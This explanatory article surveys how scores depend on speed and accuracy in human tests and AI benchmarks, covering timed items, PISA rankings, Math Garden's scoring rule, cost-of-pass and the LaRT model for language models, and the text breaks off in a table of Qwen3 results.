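Suppose a student works at speed τ = −0.5 in an imaginary population where speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ρ is −0.76. The student's answers alone give an ability estimate of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.4. Because most people are near the average ability of 0, the model lowers this estimate to 0.43. Slow people in this population tend to show higher ability, so the model then raises it to 0.57. But if the student's slope is g = 0.5, working at average speed would reduce their ability by 0.25. Raising the estimate is still right for the model's purpose, which is to estimate the ability the student showed at their own slow pace.

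Tijmstra and Bolsinova tested a related correction that adjusted each person's estimated ability using the number of questions they completed. The correction lowered the correlation between estimated ability and ability at the intended speed from 0.83 to 0.80 when ρ was −0.47, and raised it from 0.89 to 0.90 when ρ was 0.28. The method relies on differences between people, which don't necessarily show how any one person would perform at another speed.

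Adjusting Eva's and Finn's scores to a common speed requires their slopes, and estimating a slope requires observing the same person at two or more speeds. Mutak et al. describe three ways to get such data. Researchers can impose different time limits, although practice and the order of the conditions may affect the results. If an outside measure of skill exists, such as a chess rating, they can group people with similar ratings and assume that each group shares one curve. They can also use natural changes in pace during a test, provided that people do change pace and that fatigue or practice doesn't explain the change in their accuracy.

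If we only wanted to compare people at one speed, we could make everyone work at that speed and would not need slopes. In *Can Response Speed Be Fixed Experimentally*, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2015) doubt that this is easy in practice and argue that fixing speed gives an unconfounded measure of ability only under restrictive assumptions.

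## What happened when human tests controlled or modelled speed

If people's scores depend on the pace they choose, a tester can try to set the pace for them. Goldhammer (2015), in *Measuring ability, speed, or both?*, argued that to deal with differences in how people balance speed against accuracy, testers must control the time spent on each item. If everyone takes the same time, testers can compare people by their answers alone.

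People can still work at different speeds under a time limit for the whole test, so Goldhammer's method uses a signal on every item. The question appears, a beep sounds after a fixed time, and the person has to answer at once. Answering before the beep counts as a timing error, so the method slows hasty people down as well as speeding slow ones up.

### Tests with a time limit on every question

Goldhammer and Kröhne (2014), in *Controlling individuals' time spent on task in speeded performance measures*, tried the method on 205 high school students. The students did two simple tasks, telling figures apart and recognising words, once at their own pace and several times with the beep at different delays. As the available time fell, average ability and the differences between students both fell. Students' abilities correlated highly across the timed conditions, but weakly between the timed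 and untimed conditions.

The differences between students shrank as speed increased. They would have stayed the same if everyone had lost ability at the same rate, so the students who did best with more time probably lost the most when they had less. The high correlations suggest that the students' curves moved closer together but didn't cross very often. On these tasks, having a common speed mattered more than which speed the researchers chose.

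The researchers also rescored the untimed answers as if there had been time limits, which brought the scores closer to the timed results. Adding the logarithm of response time to the equation for the answer brought them closer still. This second method resembles Roskam's model, which van der Linden had rejected for ordinary tests. But recognising a word takes about a second, and at that scale a little more time may well help almost everyone.

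A larger study, *Controlling speed in component skills of reading* (Goldhammer, Kroehne and colleagues, 2021), tested 888 German students aged about 16. In one task, they decided whether a string of letters, such as "Mele", was a real word. In the other, they decided whether a sentence, such as "Snails are fast", was true. Students did each task first at their own pace, then with the beep and a new set of words or sentences. The beep sounded after 741 milliseconds for words and 1,500 for sentences, and students then had 300 milliseconds to press a button. Untimed answers typically took 766 milliseconds for words and 1,690 for sentences, so the time pressure was mild.

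The table shows how much of the variation in timed ability the untimed measures explained.

| Untimed measures used | Word recognition | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 29.3% | 37.4% |
| Speed only | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Ability and speed together | 43.7% | 51.7% |

The first row implies that untimed and timed ability correlate at 0.54 on the word task and 0.61 on the sentence task. If both abilities are normally distributed, about 32% of pairs of students would change order between the two conditions on the word task, and about 29% on the sentence task. These correlations are between latent abilities, so they are already corrected for the noise in a short test.

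Untimed speed explains almost none of the variation in timed ability by itself, but a good deal when combined with untimed ability. Students who worked slowly on the untimed test showed higher ability partly because they worked slowly, so the effects of speed and ability masked each other until the model included both. In the combined model for words, timed ability rose by 0.73 standard deviations for each standard deviation of untimed ability and by 0.42 for each standard deviation of untimed speed. If every student had the same slope, these weights would mean that working one standard deviation faster lowered measured ability by 0.42/0.73, or about 0.58, standard deviations. The corresponding figure for sentences is 0.54.

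The correction therefore favours fast students. The hierarchical model would have adjusted the scores in favour of slower students, because speed and ability were negatively correlated in this sample.

Differences in pace still explain only part of the disagreement. Taking untimed speed into account reduces the share of pairs in a different order, from 32% to 27% for words and from 29% to 24% for sentences. Some of the rest may come from differences in slope, which a single correction for speed can't remove. Some may come from the procedure, which narrowed the differences in speed but didn't eliminate them. Even with practice and with feedback after every question, only 66% of the answers about words and 58% of those about sentences fell inside the 300-millisecond window.

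The timed scores were nevertheless more useful. They explained 55.4% of the variation in the students' reading comprehension, compared with 36.1% for untimed ability and 45.0% for untimed ability and speed together. They were also more reliable (for words, 0.85 against 0.71, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error).

Few German students ran out of time on the reading test, so Goldhammer and colleagues think it unlikely that the timed tasks and the reading test both rewarded students who cope well with time limits. Their result counts against the suggestion by Pohl and von Davier that ability at a self-chosen pace may be the better predictor. But it concerns skills that fluent readers need to perform quickly, and it doesn't show whether a beep would improve a test of algebra. The students also took all the tests in one study, which therefore didn't test whether timed scores predict later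 outcomes.

### Side effects of a time limit

Goldhammer's remedy assumes that a time limit moves people along their own speed–accuracy curves and changes nothing else. De Boeck, Chen and Davison (2017) tested this in *Spontaneous and imposed speed of cognitive test responses* by giving a cognitive test with and without a time limit on each item.

If the assumption is right, the accuracy people lose by working faster should appear as lower ability, while the items' parameters stay the same, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. Suppose two items each have a discrimination of 1, and a person has a 50% chance of getting either right without a time limit. A limit that lowers the person's ability by half a unit should reduce both chances to 31%. If one falls to 45% and the other to 20%, no single change in ability can account for both.

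The time limit lowered accuracy, but measurement invariance failed because the limit affected some items more than others. How much accuracy a person loses by hurrying therefore depends on which items the test contains. Two people who do well on different kinds of item may swap ranks under a time limit, even if they are equally good at working fast.

Time pressure can also change how people work even when they have more time than they need. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* used Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the piece that completes a pattern, under no, mild or high time pressure. The mild limit of 20 minutes was long enough for almost everyone to finish at their normal pace. People still sped up from the first item, and their accuracy fell. The average participant finished with half the time unused.

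In the study, answers given under time pressure were less accurate than unpressured answers that took the same time, so speeding up doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. People under pressure also relied less on the more careful strategy of working out the missing piece before looking at the options. Comparing people under the same time limit therefore partly measures how they react to having a limit.

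Time pressure didn't seem to change the order of the participants very much. Accuracy had about the same relationship with intellectual ability, working memory and motivation in all three conditions. Without pressure, more able people spent longer on the hard items. This difference tended to disappear under high pressure, but they kept their advantage in accuracy. Many people can change rank while the correlation with an outside measure stays stable, so the result is weaker evidence about ranking than a direct comparison of the same people with and without a time limit.

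Time limits can also affect groups differently. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair* reviews research showing that women on average complete fewer items than men under strict limits, and that relaxing the limits often reduces gender gaps in scores. If one group tends to work more slowly than another, neither a strict limit nor a loose one is neutral between them.

### Natural changes of pace

Time limits on individual items are rare outside experiments, so most researchers have only the times that people happened to take. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2020), in *Speed accuracy tradeoff?*, used 29 data sets of this kind to examine whether a person who spends a little longer than usual on an item is more likely to get it right.

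The method estimates each person's chance of answering each item correctly, assuming their ability stays constant, and then checks whether the prediction errors are related to response time. If Ines had a 70% chance on each of two items, and answered one slowly and correctly and the other quickly and incorrectly, that is slight evidence that taking more time helps. Combining thousands of such comparisons gives the overall relationship between response time and accuracy.

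The relationship between response time and accuracy was inconsistent, and in many data sets spending slightly more time did not predict better accuracy. *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, the version published in 2022, adds that the relationship may depend on how hard the item is for the person answering it. People whose pace varied a lot tended to have lower ability, and response time usually predicted only weakly whether an answer was right.

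De Boeck, Chen and Davison found a similar pattern in their own data, so this result need not contradict theirs. Within each condition, faster answers tended to be more accurate, although the strength of the effect varied between items. They attribute this to changes in the person's mental capacity during the test, which raise or lower speed and accuracy together.

The two effects can coexist. Suppose Ines concentrates on half the questions and is distracted on the other half.

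| | Concentrating | Distracted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 40 seconds, 80% right | 60 seconds, 60% right | 50 seconds, 70% right |
| 30-second limit | 20 seconds, 70% right | 30 seconds, 50% right | 25 seconds, 60% right |

In either condition, her slow answers are less accurate than her fast ones, because distraction causes both the delay and the errors. But the time limit lowers her accuracy by ten percentage points whether she is concentrating or distracted. Someone who saw only the top row might wrongly advise her to hurry.

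The size of the change in speed also matters. If accuracy levels off as people slow down, someone already working at a comfortable pace gains little from a few extra seconds, but a strict time limit can force them to work at speeds where accuracy drops quickly. Domingue and colleagues found evidence for this in the same 29 data sets. Among very fast answers, the slower ones tended to be more accurate, and time limits consistently reduced accuracy.

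The type of thinking may explain why the relationship between time and accuracy differs between items. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) distinguishes automatic processes, such as recalling a fact, from controlled ones, such as reasoning in steps. In the German study, students who took longer than expected over a real word were generally less likely to judge it correctly, but with invented words the extra time went with better accuracy. A fluent reader recognises a familiar word immediately, so hesitation suggests the reader may not know it, whereas rejecting a plausible invented word takes some checking.

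Researchers still sometimes confuse these within-person effects with differences between people. Bacci et al. (2026) describe a "negative speed-accuracy trade-off" in computer-based mathematics tests, where abler people spend more time on the items and less able people answer faster but less accurately. This pattern is a negative correlation between speed and ability across people rather than a tradeoff within one person.

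### Following changes in speed through a test

Instead of looking at single answers, Mutak et al. modelled gradual changes in each person's speed and ability. Their model replaces the two constants of the hierarchical model with straight lines:

ability = θ₀ + θ₁X

speed = τ₀ + τ₁X

X is the position in the test, starting at 0 for the first item and approaching 1 at the end. θ₀ and τ₀ are the person's ability and speed at the start, and θ₁ and τ₁ are how much each would change over the whole test. If a student taking a twelve-item test has τ₁ = 0.5 and θ₁ = −0.6, then by the last item they are working about 1.6 times as fast as at the start, and their chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly has fallen from 50% to 37%. The correlation between θ₁ and τ₁ shows whether people who speed up tend to become less accurate.

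The model was fitted to computer-based tests from PISA 2018, using 12 mathematics items and 20 science items. The correlation between speed and accuracy was negative in all four groups, ranging from −0.89 for mathematics in English-speaking North America to −0.26 for science in Spanish-speaking Latin America. Some students, however, became both faster and more accurate, or both slower and less accurate.

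| Test and region | Students | Share with the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, North America | 1,998 | 11.8% |
| Mathematics, Latin America | 4,612 | 27.2% |
| Science, North America | 1,875 | 33% |
| Science, Latin America | 4,390 | 47% |

These shares are weaker evidence of individual differences than they seem, because they largely restate the correlations. If changes in speed and ability have a bivariate normal distribution, as the model assumes, a correlation of −0.89 implies that about 15% of students will show the opposite pattern, and −0.26 implies about 42%. The model also can't separate a general change in pace from a change in how much time the later items need. The shares therefore describe changes relative to the average student, and a student who speeds up less than average counts as slowing down.

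A negative correlation doesn't prove that students were trading accuracy for speed, either. A capable student who stops trying halfway through will also get faster and less accurate. The model fitted the response times well except for the fastest 5%, where one would expect to find students clicking through without reading. Overall, it fitted only slightly better than a model with constant speed and ability, although it estimated considerable changes in both.

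Other models assume that a person's speed is constant during a test but let it change between tests. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Response Times with Dynamic Latent Ability* extends Thissen's equation for response time and gives each person a separate speed for each day. This model suits students who take tests repeatedly, but it can't detect when someone starts a test carefully and rushes at the end.

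### PISA country rankings

PISA tests reading, mathematics and science, and many people read its results as a ranking of countries. As on an AI leaderboard, a single score determines the order, and test takers differ in how they use their time.

Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier (2021), in *Reframing rankings in educational assessments*, used computer logs from PISA tests to separate accuracy, speed and response propensity, which is how many questions students answer in the time available. *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021), the announcement from Pohl's university, Freie Universität Berlin, describes students in some countries working carefully and accurately but answering fewer questions, while those in others tended to finish quickly and make more mistakes. The ranking of countries can change with the weight given to each aspect.

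Scoring rules weight speed against accuracy even when nobody intends them to. Suppose students in country A reach 34 of 40 questions on average and answer 70% of those correctly, while students in country B reach all 40 and answer 62% correctly. Country B gets more questions right, 24.8 to 23.8, but country A is more accurate on the questions it reaches. According to Goldhammer and colleagues, PISA marks skipped questions as wrong but treats questions a student never reached as missing information, which favours country A. An AI benchmark that marks truncated answers as wrong follows the opposite rule and would favour country B.

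The three researchers suggested a composite score that takes the different aspects into account, but somebody has to choose the weights, as with a penalty for time. That choice can change the ranking. Suppose A is 0.5 standard deviations above the international average in accuracy and 0.4 below it in speed, while B is 0.1 above average in accuracy and 0.3 above in speed. If speed has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.5 − 0.9w and B scores 0.1 + 0.2w, so A ranks above B only if speed counts for less than about 36% of the total.

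Reporting the aspects separately avoids this problem but doesn't always produce a single ranking. In *Why we shouldn't write off PISA*, an opinion piece in The Educator, the same three researchers recommend publishing findings about test-taking behaviour alongside achievement. They want to keep PISA, which they regard as among the best tools for comparing what students know. They argue that a country whose students lack knowledge needs a different remedy from one whose students manage their time badly or don't try, and that a single score can't distinguish the two.

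A separate study of effort suggests how far a country's PISA rank could move. According to Education Week's *If Students Aren't Trying on International Tests* (2018), researchers estimated how students who hadn't taken the test seriously would have answered the questions they left out, based on their other answers and those of similar students. If all of Portugal's students had made a full effort, the country might have risen from 31st place to 19th or 16th, depending on the statistical model. Sweden could have gained up to 11 places and Norway up to nine. Most countries at the very top and bottom would have moved little or not at all.

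These figures concern effort, so they can't be used to estimate what would happen if students in every country worked at the same speed. The three-place difference between the two results for Portugal comes entirely from the choice of model. But the figures suggest that how students behave during the test can matter a great deal in the middle of the table, where small differences in score probably separate many countries.

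The PISA 2025 results, released in September 2026, came with some information about students' behaviour during the test. Chalkbeat (2026) reported that American students were less likely than students elsewhere to answer hastily, which suggests that most of them took the test seriously. The OECD, which runs PISA, warned that it could not rule out bias in the US results because of incomplete responses from schools. Hasty answering is only part of what Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier wanted reported. Measuring it does not identify students who worked carefully and ran out of time.

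## Scoring rules that put a price on time

Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier suggested weighting speed and accuracy after students had taken the test, when nobody could change how they had worked. A tester can also decide beforehand what time is worth and tell the test takers, who can then choose their pace to suit. Maris and van der Maas proposed such a rule in *Speed-accuracy response models* (2012). It is known as the signed residual time rule:

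score = (2x − 1)(d − t)

Here x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the time limit for the question, and t is the time taken. A correct answer earns one point per second left, and a wrong answer loses one point per second left. With a limit of 20 seconds, an answer after 5 seconds earns 15 points if correct and loses 15 if wrong. A wrong answer after 19 seconds loses only 1 point.

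Under this rule, each extra second of thought reduces the points at stake. Suppose Lena has worked on a question for 5 seconds and has a 90% chance of being right if she answers now. Her expected score is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 12. A second later only 14 points are at stake, so waiting improves her expected score only if it raises her chance of being right above 92.9%. If her chance were 60% now, waiting would only have to raise it above 60.7%. The more likely she already is to be right, the more another second must improve her chance to be worthwhile.

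### The model behind the rule

Psychometricians usually start with assumptions about how people answer and then work out how to score them. Maris and van der Maas started with the score. They assumed that a person's total score contains everything that the answers and times reveal about ability, and derived the probabilities that would make this true. If m stands for θ − b, the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, then the likelihood of giving answer x at time t is proportional to

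exp((2x − 1)(d − t)m)

The chance of a correct answer at any time before the limit comes from integrating this expression over t from 0 to d, once for correct answers and once for wrong ones:

correct: (e^(dm) − 1)/m

wrong: (1 − e^(−dm))/m

The first quantity is e^(dm) times the second, so the odds of a correct answer are e^(dm) to 1. As a probability, this is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − b)))

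This is the logistic version of the IRT formula, with the time limit d in place of the discrimination a. A longer limit therefore makes an item better at separating people whose abilities lie on either side of its difficulty. Suppose Lena's ability is 0.05 above an item's difficulty and Omar's is 0.05 below it. These differences are small because the formula multiplies them by the limit in seconds. With a limit of 10 seconds, their chances of answering correctly are 62% and 38%. With 20 seconds they are 73% and 27%, and with 40 seconds 88% and 12%. Lena's chance is higher at every limit, because P(correct) rises with θ for every positive d.

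Omar's chance of answering correctly falls as he gets more time. That might happen on a question with a tempting wrong answer, but it is hard to believe for a question like 7 × 8. In practice, a longer time limit may also make items easier, which would lower b. The order would still hold if b fell by the same amount for everyone.

*Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* (Marsman, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues, 2019) compares this model with van der Linden's. Unlike his, this model doesn't assume conditional independence. For example, with the 20-second limit, Lena's correct answers take 8.4 seconds on average and her wrong ones 11.6. The model also has no speed parameter. A single number for each person, θ, determines both their accuracy and their times, so the model rules out crossing curves like Eva's and Finn's by assumption.

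That holds only if test takers know the rule, care about the points and find the pace that suits their ability. Two people of equal ability must then work equally fast. Extra time must also help everyone equally, or changing the time limit could still reverse their order.

### Math Garden

The rule's main use has been in Math Garden, a Dutch website where primary school children practise arithmetic. As Hofman, Jansen and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach*, the screen showed one coin for each second of the time limit, and a coin disappeared every second. A child won the remaining coins for a correct answer and lost that many for a wrong one. Children could also click a question mark to skip the question without winning or losing coins. By the end of 2017, more than 200,000 children were regularly using Math Garden and its sister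 site for language.

The designers wanted children to get about 75% of questions right, because failing half of them would be discouraging. But a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence of ability, and the time it took is stronger evidence. They also hoped that stating the scoring rule would reduce the differences in how children balanced speed against accuracy.

The evidence on whether it did is mixed. *High speed high stakes scoring rule*, which reports on a three-year project, found that the rule gave valid and reliable estimates of ability in mathematics, statistics and chess, and worked equally well for people who differed in risk taking. But Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2020), in *Accounting for individual differences in speed*, found large differences in pace that the model couldn't explain. They analysed 3,099 children's answers to 31 single-digit multiplication questions with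 a 20-second limit. If some children are generally faster than others, their times on different questions will be correlated. One common factor accounted for about 33% of the variation in times (an eigenvalue of 10.26 out of 31), compared with only 8% or 9% in data simulated from the model. Some children may have been slow typists, but that would also distort a score that treats their slowness as a lack of ability.

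Tijmstra and Bolsinova then used simulations to see how much harm this does. They simplified the rule to four scores, from 0 for a fast wrong answer to 3 for a fast correct one, and simulated people who differed in pace as well as ability. On a 40-question test where pace and ability were uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the ability estimates was 0.159 without a speed parameter and 0.115 with one. The estimated reliability, calculated from each model, was nevertheless higher without the speed parameter (0.908 against 0.886), because that model treated every difference in pace as information about ability.

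Math Garden dropped the rule in 2019, partly because schools and teachers had complained that children hated losing so many coins for a quick mistake, according to *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025). The response times for wrong answers also contradicted the model, which predicts that abler children take longer than less able ones when they get a question wrong. The abler children were actually faster, perhaps because their mistakes were careless.

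The new rule still awards the remaining coins for a correct answer, but a wrong answer now usually loses a fixed number of coins equal to 10% of the time limit in seconds. With a 20-second limit, a mistake after 8 seconds loses 2 coins instead of 12. This can change who comes first. Suppose Noor answers ten questions in 5 seconds each and gets eight right, while Sam takes 10 seconds on each and gets all ten right. Sam wins 100 to 90 under the old rule, but Noor wins 116 to 100 under the new one.

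The change was also an unplanned test of whether children respond to the scoring rule. Under the new rule, a child who is 60% sure after 5 seconds should wait another second only if it will make them more than 63.8% sure, compared with 60.7% before. Children who wanted as many coins as possible should therefore have answered sooner. Vermeiren and colleagues compared a million answers to addition questions under each rule and found no difference in the distribution of times. They were glad because they had worried about encouraging guessing, but the result also suggests that the children weren't adjusting their pace to the penalty for a mistake, as the original model requires. The point values in Fan and colleagues' exams had similarly little effect on reasoning models.

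### Cost per correct answer

An evaluator can combine time and accuracy afterwards even if nobody announced a time penalty beforehand. Experimental psychologists often use the inverse efficiency score, which James Townsend and Gregory Ashby proposed in 1978. It divides a person's average response time by the proportion of answers they got right, so lower scores are better. *Combining speed and accuracy in cognitive psychology* (Bruyer and Brysbaert, 2011) gives the example of someone who averages 652 milliseconds with 5% errors, for a score of 652/0.95 = 686 milliseconds.

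Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, apply the same ratio to AI models, with dollars in place of milliseconds:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability R, a correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average. Cost-of-pass is therefore the expected cost of running the model until it succeeds. This cost is infinite if the model can never solve the problem. To keep the averages finite, Erol and colleagues include the option of hiring a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right.

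The ten models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their prices are out of date. Their ranking depended heavily on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much per correct answer as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Both models could add, so only their prices mattered. On competition problems from the 2024 AIME, the average cost was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with Llama, assuming the human expert took over wherever that was cheaper.

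Ranking models by tokens per correct answer can give a different order than ranking them by accuracy, even when their accuracies are close. If model A gets 70% of questions right using 3,000 tokens per question, and model B gets 80% right using 8,000, then B is more accurate, but A uses about 4,300 tokens per correct answer and B uses 10,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
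| Tokens per question | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens per correct answer | about 4,290 | 10,000 |
| Net value if a correct answer is worth 20,000 tokens | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| Net value if a correct answer is worth 100,000 tokens | 67,000 | 72,000 |

The last two rows use a linear value function. If a correct answer is worth V tokens, A's net value per question is 0.7V − 3,000 and B's is 0.8V − 8,000. They are equal when V = 50,000, because B uses 5,000 more tokens per question and its accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, so each extra correct answer takes 50,000 more tokens. A user who values a correct answer at more than that should choose B, although B uses more than twice as many tokens per correct answer on average. A leaderboard that lists cost beside accuracy leaves readers to decide how much a correct answer is worth.

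The ratio always favours A because it is calculated as if the user can keep trying. If the user can recognise a correct answer and the attempts are independent, the ratio is the right way to compare A and B. Running A a second time whenever it fails would give 91% accuracy for an average of 3,900 tokens, which is more accurate than B and uses fewer tokens. But if A always fails on the same 30% of questions, the second attempt uses more tokens and adds no correct answers. And if the user can't tell whether an answer is right, they don't know when to stop.

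Without a way to check answers, the ratio can give absurd results. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions, using one token per question, uses 4 tokens per correct answer and beats both models. Paying for a better single answer is also almost impossible to justify by this ratio. Erol and colleagues tried majority voting, which runs a model several times and takes the most common answer, and found that it didn't lower the best available cost per correct answer on any of six tests. It could hardly have done so, because three runs cost three times as much and would have to more than triple the success rate. The extra runs might still be worthwhile for someone who gets one chance at an important question.

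### Objections from experimental psychology

Psychologists have used such ratios for longer and have found problems with them. Bruyer and Brysbaert had hoped to recommend the inverse efficiency score, but found that it often made results less clear, partly because it combines two noisy measurements. They checked it on data from 975 people who decided whether strings of letters were French words. Word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times between words, but only 12% of the variation in inverse efficiency. It explained the same share of both (28%) only for words that at least 90% of people got right, and Bruyer and Brysbaert advise against using the score when accuracy is lower than that.

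Errors also count for more as accuracy falls. The score multiplies response time by 1.1 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%. A drop from 20% to 10% doubles the multiplier, and on a 20-question test that drop is only two answers. This is a weaker objection to cost-of-pass, since a model that succeeds half as often does need twice as many attempts. But cost-of-pass is still noisy at low accuracy, and AI benchmarks are often hard enough for accuracy to be well below 90%.

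Townsend and Ashby warned against using their score when people trade speed for accuracy. The score is meant for cases where slower conditions also produce more errors. Stafford (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, explains that efficiency scores assume time and accuracy have a linear relationship, but the real one is curved. For example, models A and B could be the same model at two effort settings. The number of tokens it used per correct answer would then rise from about 4,290 to 10,000, although the model hadn't changed.

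A newer alternative, the balanced integration score, converts accuracy and time to standard deviations from the average and subtracts one from the other. The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* describes a simulation in which this was the only one of four combined scores that changed little when only caution varied. In its example of three imaginary people, Amy averages 422 milliseconds with 88% accuracy, Rich 467 with 95%, and George 517 with 95%. Rich has the best balanced score, but Amy has the best inverse efficiency score, at 480 to Rich's 492.

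The balanced score depends on who else takes part, which is a drawback for rankings. If a fourth person joins with a response time of 470 milliseconds and 50% accuracy, the spread in accuracy grows, each percentage point counts for less, and Amy overtakes Rich. Adding a weak model to a leaderboard that used this score could likewise reverse the order of two good models.

Stafford prefers to fit a model of the decision itself. In the drift diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. The rate at which evidence accumulates reflects ability, and the distance between the thresholds reflects caution, so researchers can estimate the two separately. The simulations supporting this approach involve two-option choices that take about a second, which are very different from a mathematics problem that takes thousands of tokens.

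## A joint model fitted to 138 language model configurations

The drift diffusion model assumes a particular decision process, which makes it hard to apply to a long mathematical solution. Van der Linden's hierarchical model makes no such assumption and requires only a record of whether each answer was right and how long it took, so researchers can apply it to language models if they find a substitute for response time.

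Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, used the length of the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes out before its final answer. Their version, LaRT, has one equation for the answer and one for the length:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

ln T = ω − φτ + ε

T is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and θ is ability, as before. τ is still called speed, but a high τ now means a short chain. Because b is added here, a higher b means an easier problem, and difficulty in the earlier sense is −b/a. ω (omega) is the problem's time intensity, and φ (phi) is how strongly the chain's length depends on speed. The random term ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and a variance λ that differs between problems.

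Across language models, ability θ and speed τ follow a bivariate normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation ρ. On a problem with a = 1, b = −0.5, ω = 8 and φ = 0.7, a language model of average ability and speed has a 31% chance of success and typically writes about 3,000 tokens. One that is a standard deviation slower typically writes about 6,000. If ρ is −0.8, language models that slow have an average ability of 0.8, and a model with exactly that ability has a 62% chance of solving the problem.

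LaRT leaves out van der Linden's allowance for guessing, a reasonable omission for problems that aren't multiple choice. In his model, a slow person takes longer by the same factor on every question. LaRT adds a parameter, φ, that lets this factor vary between problems.

Xu and colleagues proved that the model is identifiable, meaning that two different sets of parameter values can't predict the same data. The proof requires at least three problems on which accuracy depends on ability, and three on which length depends on speed. Three are needed because the answers to a pair of problems determine only the product of how strongly each one reflects ability. A product of 0.30 could come from 0.6 and 0.5, or from 0.75 and 0.4. But if three problems have pairwise products of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, only 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 fit.

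Reversing the sign of every a and every θ would also leave the predictions unchanged, so the discriminations must have a positive sum, and so must the φs. Individual problems can still have negative discrimination, and a few in the real data did, perhaps because of a wrong answer key or a grading error.

The fitting algorithm starts from rough parameter values and draws a plausible ability and speed for each language model. It then finds the problem parameters that best fit these draws and the draws from earlier cycles. It repeats these two steps, giving each new cycle less weight, until the values settle. Finally, it fixes the problem parameters and finds the most probable ability and speed for each language model. Xu and colleagues chose this method because the sampling methods that psychometricians usually use for joint models become slow when a test has many questions.

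### The data and the correlation

Xu and colleagues collected answers from more than 80 open models, most with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They used four sets of competition mathematics problems, listed here in order of difficulty: MATH500 (500 problems), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They gave each model a zero-shot prompt, which contains only instructions and the problem, and a one-shot prompt, which adds a solved example. They counted each pairing of model and prompt as a separate configuration and dropped those with no correct answers, which left 138.

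Xu and colleagues call their 10,240-token cap generous because the reference solutions in the MATH dataset rarely exceed 1,000 tokens. But reference solutions leave out false starts, and the two open models in *When More Thinking Hurts* kept improving on AIME problems up to 12,000 tokens. The zero-shot prompt also included an instruction to give a clear and concise solution, so the lengths partly reflect how closely each model followed it.

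The correlation between speed and ability was strongly negative on all four benchmarks. It was weakest on MATH500, and Xu and colleagues report that it was stronger on harder benchmarks. Their main simulations, designed to resemble the real data, use ρ = −0.8. They conclude that harder questions require more test-time compute. They also suggest that a joint model can indicate how much ability a language model gains from the compute it uses.

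The correlation can't support that second suggestion because it compares different language models, not one model at different lengths. Van der Linden made the same point about people. The correlation could arise even if length had nothing to do with ability among similar models. Suppose half the pool are older models with an average ability of −0.8 and an average speed of 0.8, and half are reasoning models with an average ability of 0.8 and an average speed of −0.8. Even if speed and ability are unrelated within each half, the correlation across the whole pool is −0.64.

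The real pool has a mixture of this kind, including both GPT-2, from 2019, and recent models trained to reason at length, such as QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. Weak models may also explain part of the stronger correlation on hard problems. On AIME25, Xu and colleagues found that some models failed to produce a valid chain of thought and gave short, wrong answers. Such answers make ρ more negative, but they are little evidence of how much a capable model gains from thinking longer.

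### How length changes an ability estimate

A configuration's lengths measure its speed quite precisely. With 30 problems, φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the standard error of τ is about 0.18, so it is a reasonable simplification to treat τ as known. Among configurations with the same speed, ability then has a mean of ρτ and a variance of 1 − ρ². Before taking the answers into account, LaRT therefore assumes

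θ ~ N(ρτ, 1 − ρ²)

whereas plain IRT starts from N(0, 1) for everyone. Suppose the answers alone give an estimate t, with test information I. Information measures precision and equals one divided by the squared standard error. The combined estimate is an average of t and ρτ, weighted by their precision:

(I × t + ρτ / (1 − ρ²)) / (I + 1 / (1 − ρ²))

For two configurations with the same I, the denominators are equal, so only the numerators matter. If the less accurate one is slower by Δτ, it overtakes the other when its disadvantage in t is smaller than

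|ρ| |Δτ| / ((1 − ρ²) I)

With ρ = −0.8 and a speed difference of two standard deviations, this threshold is 0.44 when I = 10 and 0.044 when I = 100. Accounting for response length can therefore reverse a sizeable lead on a short test, but only a very small one on a long test.

The threshold is easier to interpret as a number of correct answers. If the problems are interchangeable, with a = 1, and a configuration solves about half of them, one more correct answer raises t by about 1.6/I. The information I then cancels out, so with ρ = −0.8, being one standard deviation slower is worth about 1.4 correct answers however many problems the test has. That is 4.6 percentage points on a 30-problem test and 0.3 on a 500-problem test.

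A language model's estimated ability in LaRT can therefore rise without the model solving more problems. If φ = 0.69 on every problem, doubling the length of each chain lowers τ by one standard deviation. A developer who did this would raise the model's estimated ability as much as 1.4 more correct answers would, even if every final answer stayed the same.

### Three Qwen3 models on AIME25

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all using the zero-shot prompt. The ranks in the table compare only these three models.

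| Model | Correct out of 30 | Mean length (tokens) | Rank in IRT | Rank in LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
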